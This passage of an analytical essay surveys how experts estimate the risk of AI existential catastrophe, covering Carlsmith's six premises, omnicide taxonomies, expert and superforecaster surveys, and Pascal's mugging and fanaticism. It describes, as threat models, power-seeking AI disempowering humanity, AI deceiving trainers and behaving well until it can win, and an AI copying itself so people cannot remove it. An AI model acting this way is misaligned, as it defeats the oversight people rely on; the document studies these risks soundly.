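The list of stories may also be incomplete. Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, points to futures in which people might survive because many powerful, misaligned AI systems kept each other in check, although nobody controlled them. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a kind of oversight, but a reader estimating how well people can switch off dangerous machines could easily leave it out. If the moderate optimist added a fifth story with a 20% chance, the risk would fall from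 6.25% to 5%.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) uses the survival stories to discuss the philosophical limits of "linear" models of risk. One practical problem is that the figures depend on each other in ways that are hard to imagine. If alignment failed because AI systems had learned to deceive their trainers, oversight would probably work badly too. If the moderate optimist therefore lowered the figure for oversight from 50% to 20%, the risk would rise to 10%.

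### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report multiplies the probabilities of the steps towards a disaster, rather than the probabilities that each way of avoiding it fails. It estimates the risk by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
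| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building versions that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

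Carlsmith doubts the second premise mainly because collections of specialised tools might do most jobs without long-term plans of their own. On the third, he thinks deception during training is possible but requires quite specific motives, and ordinary testing would reveal many problems. The fifth premise goes much further than the fourth. The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and a disaster on that scale could lead to recalls, new laws and treaties. People have already held back from human cloning, and in some countries from nuclear power.

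In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, though he had never put much faith in the exact number. Using low and high figures for each premise had given him results from about 1% to 40%, and his best guess had moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In 2025, when he left the funder Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was still substantially more worried about misalignment than he thought was typical there.

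Someone who thinks the first two premises have already come true can set both to 100%. Multiplying the other four figures then gives 9.9%, almost twice the original result. But those four figures may need to change as well. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise partly reflected the hope that researchers would have up to 50 years to solve the problem, and they will have much less time if such systems are already close.

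A known weakness of long chains of premises is that adding premises tends to lower the final estimate, because people hesitate to give any one of them a very high probability. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he already knew the longer version's result.

Carlsmith's method and the survival stories probably err in opposite directions. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Leaving out some survival stories makes the estimated risk too high. Averaging the two estimates would be a mistake, though, because they measure different things. Carlsmith considers only power-seeking AI before 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider thousands of years. If machines governed the world but left people free to run their own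 lives, Cappelen and colleagues would say that humanity had survived, but Carlsmith would very probably call it a catastrophe unless people had chosen it.

### Who would intend human extinction?

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. They ask whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution such as a company, a few individuals or an AI system. A future that fits several categories goes only into the first that applies.

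In the example that involves no intention, which resembles gradual disempowerment, machines become the main producers, customers and voters, and use farmland for other things until people starve. In the example about states, automated armies escalate a conflict faster than leaders can stop it. In another, companies fight their governments, and in a fourth, a small group that wants humanity to die uses AI to help. AI systems themselves decide to kill everyone only in the last example, after taking power with the support of some people.

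The categories show how much a single remedy would miss. For example, AI that obeyed its users perfectly would not stop a state, a company or a terrorist from using it to kill, and might make them more effective. Carlsmith's 5% estimate excludes these cases because he counts only AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. The categories don't show that any of the futures they describe is likely, since they cover everything almost by definition.

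Critch and Tsimerman also set aside falling birth rates because they focus on killing, but a population that stopped having children would die out too. This would take much longer, giving people more time to change course.

### Abundance, shared government and partnership

The essay *Beyond Catastrophe* criticizes Carlsmith for looking almost only at failure and neglecting outcomes of profound and lasting value. The criticism is a good reason not to decide whether to build AI from his estimate alone, though it doesn't count against the estimate itself. A 5% chance of catastrophe leaves a 95% chance of other outcomes, including a world without most diseases and a world much like today's.

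Philosophers and scientists have also described good futures. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that the scenarios in physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* range from utopias to dystopias. In one of the more attractive scenarios, people, machines and mixtures of the two live side by side because they respect each other's property. In another, robots do the work and everyone receives a generous income. In a third, an almost all-powerful AI helps people so discreetly that many doubt it exists.

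Abundance is the most familiar of these hopes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2024 that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in five to ten years. AI might also make the economy much larger. The world now produces about $100 trillion a year, or roughly $12,500 for each of eight billion people. If output grew tenfold, sharing a tenth of it equally would give everyone $12,500 a year, whether or not they worked. The owners of the machines could easily afford this, but people who had lost all influence couldn't force them to share.

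People and AIs could come to share government in very different ways. An AI might make so many backups of itself that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet, and they might compromise instead. Carlsmith thinks the situation would already be dire by then, and he doubts that the compromise would last, since the AI would still have reasons to seek more power and chances to get it. He is more hopeful about people choosing to share power once they understand what they are doing, and thinks this may eventually be right.

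A chosen arrangement would still need rules that work for voters who can copy themselves. A parliament could have one chamber for people and another for AI systems, and require both to approve new laws so that copies couldn't outvote people. But each side would need some way to enforce the arrangement if the other ignored it.

Partnership goes further because it also includes how the future goes for the machines. They may be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. If so, a future that is wonderful for people but depends on billions of suffering machines could still be terrible. Carlsmith sees this as another reason to work on alignment, because a system that wants to help is in a very different position from one that people force to help. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI systems might be more willing to live in peace with people who treated them as partners and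 gave them rights. Both ideas leave open whether it is fair to design a being to enjoy serving others.

Some futures are hard to call good or bad. Cappelen and colleagues imagine machines that take over the Earth but let people flourish within limits, as if in a wildlife refuge. People might come to worship the machines, and religious believers today don't generally think that serving a god makes life a nightmare. In another version, people leave for planets that AI systems don't want. Life could be pleasant in either case, but only for as long as the machines allowed it.

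### Would machine successors be us?

People might also merge with machines or give way to them entirely. Some thinkers see this as extinction, while others see it as the next stage of humanity. Several standard definitions are compatible with the second view. Bostrom has defined an existential risk as one that threatens Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include machines. Ord's use of "humanity" covers any new moral agents that humans create.

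In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli argues that whether we would go extinct if computers replaced every human depends partly on what kind of thing a person is. According to animalism, each of us is a living organism. A computer isn't one, so on this view we would be extinct. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self. Many people find this convincing when they imagine a surgeon moving their brain into another body, because they expect to wake up in the new one.

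Animalists can extend "us" to new biological species that descend from humans and keep much of their culture. Sauchelli tests this view with a case in which pollution forces people to replace everything except their brains and nerves with artificial parts. They keep their memories and plans, and may later return to biological bodies. Animalists would have to say that humanity had gone extinct in this case, and Sauchelli suspects that most people who study existential risk would disagree.

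The psychological approach doesn't automatically include AI either. If consciousness requires living tissue, ordinary computers can't have minds like ours. But if having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of, a conscious AI with the right kind of memories, plans and character could be one of us. Sauchelli doubts that today's kinds of AI qualify, because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that makes us who we are. He adds that they might deserve moral concern anyway, as many animals do.

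If machines killed eight billion people, however, those people would not have survived just because the machines counted as human. Someone whose mind was copied into a computer might have a claim to have lived on, but a newly trained AI would have no one's memories or plans. It could join humanity as a baby does, but that wouldn't keep anyone else alive.

Carlsmith's 95% for his last premise leaves a small chance that the successors' future would be valuable. Some people hope that all intelligent beings will eventually discover the same moral truths and act on them. Carlsmith doubts this, and gives the example of an AI trained to lose at chess, which wouldn't conclude that it ought to win just because it became more intelligent. Successors might still be happy, or share some human values by luck. Carlsmith's main objection is to people losing power by accident, before they know enough to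 judge what should come after them.

A gradual change that people chose would avoid that objection and need not kill anyone. Even then, animalists and supporters of the psychological approach could disagree about whether anyone had survived it. That is a good reason to avoid irreversible steps while that question is unsettled.

### Near-certain disaster or ordinary technology

Experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists personal estimates ranging from 0% for Yann LeCun to 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, both of whom won the Turing Award for their work on AI. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is not quite comparable because it covers misuse and wars between states as well as failures of AI itself.

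The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is even more pessimistic than Hinton. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They expect training to produce strange goals, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar that they now satisfy with artificial sweeteners. They think very few of these goals would be best served by keeping humans alive, and that developers couldn't learn from the first fatal mistake because nobody would survive it.

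MIRI's near-certainty applies only if someone builds superintelligence, which is why MIRI calls for an international halt. Of the survival stories, it gives alignment and oversight almost no chance and puts its hope in a ban. Someone who agreed with MIRI but gave a lasting ban a 50% chance would put the overall risk at about 50%.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in contrast, think AI will change the world as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They treat inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products as separate steps. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Slow adoption gives people time to find faults, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work. They also doubt that an AI that takes its instructions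 too literally would get enough power to destroy the world, because it would fail at small jobs first and nobody would trust it with large ones. They still expect accidents and misuse, and want societies to become better at recovering from them.

This view combines doubts about how powerful AI can become with confidence in ordinary methods of control, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four survival stories. That supports Dung's complaint that the list is incomplete.

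The two sides disagree most about whether an AI's success with small jobs is good evidence about large ones. For most technologies it is, but MIRI argues that a sufficiently capable AI could understand its instructions perfectly, behave well while it was weak, and stop behaving well once it could win. This is a serious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, but it assumes that training will produce systems with lasting goals and the patience to hide them, and neither is close to certain. MIRI's confidence therefore seems too high.

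Most employers still need people, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but AI has taken over research work at Anthropic much more quickly. If dangerous systems first appear inside the companies that build them, slow adoption by hospitals and factories won't help much.

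## How far estimates of an unprecedented catastrophe can be trusted

Experts' estimates of the risk from AI run from 0% to near certainty. Insurers can check their estimates of house fire risk against thousands of past fires, but nobody can check an estimate of human extinction risk that way. Such an estimate has to come from an argument or from the judgement of people who have thought about the subject, and both can be wrong.

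### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the physicists' argument is sound. The full probability also has to include the chance that they made a mistake. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

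P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would leave a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster follows is then one in a million. The chance that the argument is sound and disaster happens anyway adds just under one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the physicists' figure. If the disaster did happen, a mistake in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than extraordinary bad luck.

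The chance that the physicists made a mistake may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model of biomedical research, that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many mistakes never lead to a retraction. Some mistakes are in the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, leaving out the heat from radioactive decay, which was then unknown. Others are in the model. American physicists understood the theory behind the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, but they ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Still others are simple slips. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because two programs used different units.

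The hardest number to justify is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. A mistake in an argument for safety removes one reason for thinking an experiment safe, but it doesn't make the experiment dangerous. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total chance of disaster would be about two in a billion, and correcting for a possible flaw would hardly matter.

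Ord and colleagues also argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they say that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel out. They apply the method to their own paper too. Even if the paper had a 90% chance of being wrong, the 10% chance that it is right would raise the estimate in the example from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

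### The particle colliders

Around 2000, some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into more of the same. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe and have not destroyed the Moon or stars. One influential analysis used this kind of evidence to put the risk below two in a billion per year. But Ord and colleagues note that the analysis took about 30 steps. A one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake.

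In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. People could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The flaw turned out not to matter, because their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls that when he criticised the strangelet risk assessments in 2000, colleagues resisted even the elementary point that the size of a disaster matters as well as its probability. If the chance of destroying the Earth is at most two in 100,000, expected deaths could be as high as about 100,000 among people now alive, or very roughly ten trillion if future people count. These are upper limits, and the true figures could be close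 to zero. Kent therefore also wants a lower limit on the probability, and a comparison with other possible disasters, before such numbers influence anyone. Otherwise tiny chances of enormous outcomes would take over every decision, a problem known as Pascal's mugging.

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised a similar fear about black holes. Its physicists gave three arguments, each of which would still help if the earlier ones failed: any black holes would evaporate, any that didn't would keep an electric charge that made them easier for ordinary matter to stop, and any dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that are still visible. One of the physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a figure means little when the chance of an error in the estimate is much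 larger.

Ord and colleagues thought the three arguments together were much stronger than any one of them, but still not enough. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive had to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below about 0.15%, and nobody had shown that it was. People who assess AI risk are in a worse position, because they have no natural equivalent of cosmic rays to use as evidence.

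### Estimates near certainty

The same correction lowers estimates that are close to 100%. In the table, each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is 20%.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Risk after the correction |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 99% | 91.1% |

The strong optimist in the survival-story calculation would have to raise the chance of destruction from 0.01% to about 2%. Someone nearly as sure of disaster as MIRI would have to raise the chance of survival from 1% to almost 9%. Neither has the exceptionally reliable argument needed to justify their original confidence.

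In the collider case, correcting for possible flaws in the argument barely changes middling estimates because flaws are rare. Arguments about AI depend on untested claims about goals, training and politics, so a 50% chance of a serious flaw isn't absurd. A 5% estimate of catastrophe would then become 3% if the risk were 1% when the argument is flawed, or 12.5% if it were 20%. The corrected estimate would depend mostly on what someone believed about AI before hearing the argument.

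### How multiplication goes wrong

Some estimates, including Carlsmith's six-premise estimate, come from multiplying the probabilities of several premises. This works only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. If six independent premises each have a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is about 4.7%.

Now suppose all six premises depend on whether advanced AI is hard to control, and there is a 50% chance that it is. If so, each premise has a 90% chance of being true. Otherwise each has a 30% chance. Each premise still has a 60% chance on its own, but the chance that all six are true is now about 27%. Learning that one premise is true should raise the probability of the next to 75%, and by the sixth it should be almost 90%. Carlsmith's probabilities are meant to allow for this, but it is hard to imagine a world in which five surprising things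 have already happened, and anyone who doesn't raise the later probabilities enough will get a final estimate that is too low.

Safety estimates can also be too optimistic if they ignore correlation between failures. Four independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail once in 10,000 cases. If there is also a 1% chance of an AI deceptive enough to defeat all four, the risk is at least 1%, a hundred times as high.

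Multiplying the probabilities of the steps along one route to disaster leaves out the other routes. If five independent routes each have a 2% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. A careful analysis of any one route would give 2%, which a reader could easily mistake for the whole risk.

### What AI researchers said

Asking many experts avoids relying on one chain of reasoning. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. Researchers worried about AI may have been more or less willing to reply than others, and the answers alone don't show which.

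| Cause of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row is a reason to be cautious about relying on these numbers. Failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so a disaster from that cause can't be more likely than one from AI in general. Different people answered each version of the question. The medians may also exaggerate the inconsistency because people like round numbers such as 5% and 10%, but the means are in the wrong order too.

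Wording affected dates even more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date was 2116 for every *occupation*, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. The expected wait for the first of these milestones doubled, from 17 years to 34, when researchers were asked how likely it was by a given year instead of when it would reach a given probability. The paper also cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was put, with much lower figures after they saw example odds of rare events. Researchers who are used to working with numbers may be less suggestible, but nobody has shown by how much.

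Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people a similar question before a Harvard event on the subject, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%. These people had chosen to attend, the wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced in the two years since the researchers' survey, so the gap between the two surveys can't be attributed to any one cause.

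### Experts against superforecasters

Experts in AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting, so the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 brought together specialists in particular risks and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead. The 169 participants exchanged arguments for four months and could earn money for accuracy and persuasiveness.

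According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. These figures should be lower than those in the survey of researchers, because the survey also counted futures in which people survive but lose control.

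The discussions changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially about distant events, where mistakes wouldn't embarrass them soon. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, which suggests that general pessimism had some influence. Recruitment may have mattered too, since about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

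Part of the disagreement was about whether very powerful AI would arrive at all. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters gave AGI, defined as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the economy as much, only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. When asked to assume that such AI would arrive by then, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI.

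### How the forecasts fared

By mid-2025, the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
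| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four misses are correlated, since anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong. They are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating how cheap hydrogen would become and how much carbon would be captured. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

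Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the AI results don't show that the experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk is better than the superforecasters' 0.38%. The results do count against the superforecasters' view that powerful AI was far away. By the superforecasters' own reasoning, an earlier arrival should raise their estimate of extinction risk, though even quadrupling it would leave it below 3%.

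Other groups have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad results. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on tests of advanced mathematics and machine-learning research. But they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. People can clearly forecast some test scores a year ahead, but that does not show that they can forecast what society will do.

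In 2026, AI continued to reach milestones earlier than experts had forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A proof found with AI solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected AI to take 27 years to solve such a problem.

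The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes new forecasts that the same panel made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One question was how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, up from a record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

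Superforecasters on the panel now give an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date for it is 2047. This AGI only has to do non-physical work, so the forecast isn't directly comparable with the 13% from 2022, but the change is too large to come from the definition alone. Extinction estimates that assumed powerful AI was unlikely this century need revising. Estimates that assumed people could control it are harder to test, because progress on benchmarks doesn't show whether people can.

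### A range or a single number

Someone who doesn't trust any single figure can give a range instead, such as 1% to 20%. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability, meaning a set of values none of which the evidence singles out. If a coin has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses, the evidence supports a 50% probability of heads on the next toss. People might also give 50% for a bent coin that nobody has tossed, but only because they have no reason to favour either side, and a range would describe what they know more accurately.

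The formula for flawed arguments gives such a range when nobody can say how likely disaster would be if the argument failed. In the example with an estimate of one in a billion and a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the total probability of disaster could be anywhere from about one in a billion to about one in a thousand. A second, independent argument with the same chance of a flaw would reduce the upper end to about one in a million. Averaging opinions hides a range without narrowing it, but more evidence of the right kind can narrow it.

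A range is better than a single number for the probability of AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases, different wordings give different answers, and informed people still disagree after months of discussion. Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't yet know how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events. Kent argues, in a discussion of consciousness, that people should widen their own uncertainty when thoughtful people disagree radically and every position has problems, and this applies just as well to AI catastrophe. A single number is more defensible where there are many similar past cases, as with house fires, or where someone will soon be able to score it. If everyone in the tournament had answered "somewhere between 1% and 90%", nobody could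 have told how badly its forecasters had underestimated AI.

The ends of a range can be as arbitrary as a single number, and a range that included every expert's estimate would be useless because it would run from 0% to nearly 100%. People given a range also still have to decide what to do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that because doing nothing is also a choice, risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities.

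An uncertain estimate can still guide a decision if every figure in its range leads to the same choice. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%, a range of 3% to 20% is enough to justify it. A range of 0.4% to 16%, roughly from the superforecasters' median to the researchers' mean, is not enough because it includes risks below 1%. A government would then have to look for better evidence or decide how much weight to give the worse possibilities.

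## Whether small chances of enormous outcomes should decide a choice

Some philosophers would give existential risk priority whether it is 1% or 20%, because so many future lives depend on avoiding a catastrophe. The best-known calculation is by Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He assumes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people could live on it at a time. If each lived for about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten million billion. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth

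10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives

This is an expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Such a small reduction in risk would usually save nobody.

Bostrom considers this a cautious figure because it leaves out space travel and digital minds. If minds could run on computers across the reachable universe, he estimates that there could be at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Even if that estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom gives only 10²⁰ in his paper, which is too low by a factor of ten billion, as someone pointed out in a forum thread called *help me understand this expected value calculation*. Correcting the error doesn't change his conclusion, which is a little worrying because an argument that holds despite an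 error that large doesn't depend much on evidence.

He concludes that people who want to help humanity as a whole should usually try to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. He offers this as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims too. Beckstead's *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* lists four ethical questions behind such arguments. Beckstead answers that it matters that people exist in the future, that extra periods of flourishing do not add less and less value, that future benefits should not count for less, and that people should maximise expected value in a one-off gamble with a low chance of success and very high stakes. The last answer is the hardest to accept, because it can commit people to gambles that look absurd.

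### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky invented the standard example in 2007, and *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one he would lose by giving up the money. He can't find a mistake in the arithmetic, and he hands over the wallet.

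Pascal could have refused to give the mugger a single probability that covered every promise, however generous. Earlier in the dialogue, he sensibly thinks the mugger is less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. If he also halved his probability whenever the promise doubled, the mugger would gain nothing by promising more. But Pascal would need a reason to keep lowering it that fast, and it isn't obvious why someone who could add a quadrillion days to a life would be half as likely to add two quadrillion.

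Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with extinction risk. A stranger in a pub tells one of Pascal's descendants that a secret group is about to release a deadly plague. The brewery that makes the pub's beer also develops vaccines, and it will finish the only one in time if it sells one more pint. The descendant puts the chance that the plague is real at one in a billion, and the chance that the rest of the story is true at one in a million. Multiplying these chances by Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives gives the pint an expected value of ten lives. The descendant objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, but the stranger calculates that the pint is still worth a tenth of a life, so the descendant buys it.

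### From a good trade to a hopeless gamble

Much weaker assumptions than expected value also imply that small chances of enormous outcomes should decide a choice, so rejecting expected value is not enough to avoid that conclusion. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

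| Trades accepted | Years of happy life on offer | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than one in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like a good one, but someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives a moral version that starts with saving one life for certain. The next option is a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives, and each later option offers vastly more lives at 99.9999% of the previous probability. After about 14 million steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. The argument needs only two premises. One is that a large enough increase in the number of lives saved always outweighs a slightly lower chance of success. The other is transitivity, which means that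 if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The conclusion is fanaticism, the view that a gamble with any chance of success, however small, is better than any certain good, however large, if the prize is big enough. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness. Anyone who rejects it must either give up transitivity or be "timid", which means sometimes refusing to accept a very slightly lower chance of success no matter how much bigger the prize gets. Giving up transitivity is unattractive because a person could pay for each of the devil's trades and then pay again to get the first ticket back.

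Accepting fanaticism also causes problems. In one version of the St Petersburg gamble, someone has a 1/2 chance of saving two lives, a 1/4 chance of saving four, a 1/8 chance of saving eight, and so on without end. Each possible result adds one life to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, but every actual result is finite. Whatever number of lives someone saved, they would therefore want to exchange it for another try, even though they would be taking the same gamble again. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless view either leads to something like this or denies that an option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well whatever happens. A fanatic must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, which makes Pascal's original wager about heaven hard to refuse.

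Wilkinson thinks people should distrust the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, because they handle low probabilities badly. In one experiment, many subjects wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This is a reason to take 1% risks more seriously than people usually do, but a much weaker reason to act on a chance of one in 10 quadrillion, because few people could explain why they chose that number rather than one a thousand times smaller.

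### Ways out and what they cost

If value has an upper limit, no prize can be large enough to make up for a tiny probability. Suppose nothing could be worth more than saving 10 billion lives. The stranger's pint, with its one in a quadrillion chance, would be worth at most a hundred-thousandth of a life. A one in a thousand chance of preventing extinction could still be worth up to 10 million lives, so with a limit at this level we could dismiss the mugger without dismissing serious risks.

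However, a limit gives strange results for outcomes close to it. Beckstead and Thomas describe a choice between two coin tosses:

- Heads brings 10¹⁰ happy years, and tails brings an hour of misery.
- Heads brings 10⁸⁰ happy years, and tails brings an hour and one second of misery.

If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the limit, the first toss is better, because the extra second of misery matters more than all the extra years. The importance of helping people today would also depend on events unrelated to them. If enough civilisations had flourished in distant galaxies, the universe might already be near the limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, objects that a limit changes how people rank even finite outcomes, merely to avoid technical problems with infinite ones. He shows how to give gambles like St Petersburg precise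 infinite values, which makes them easier to compare. But whatever result a person got from the St Petersburg gamble, they would still want to exchange it for another try.

Wilkinson supports the point about distant events with an example about ancient Egypt. He also uses an example about ancient India to argue that people who reject fanaticism may be unable to rank two options today, even though they know they would rank them the same way whatever they learned tomorrow. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021) is not persuaded by the Indian example or by Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies, because the general principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism. This weakens the case for fanaticism but doesn't make the timid alternatives easier to accept.

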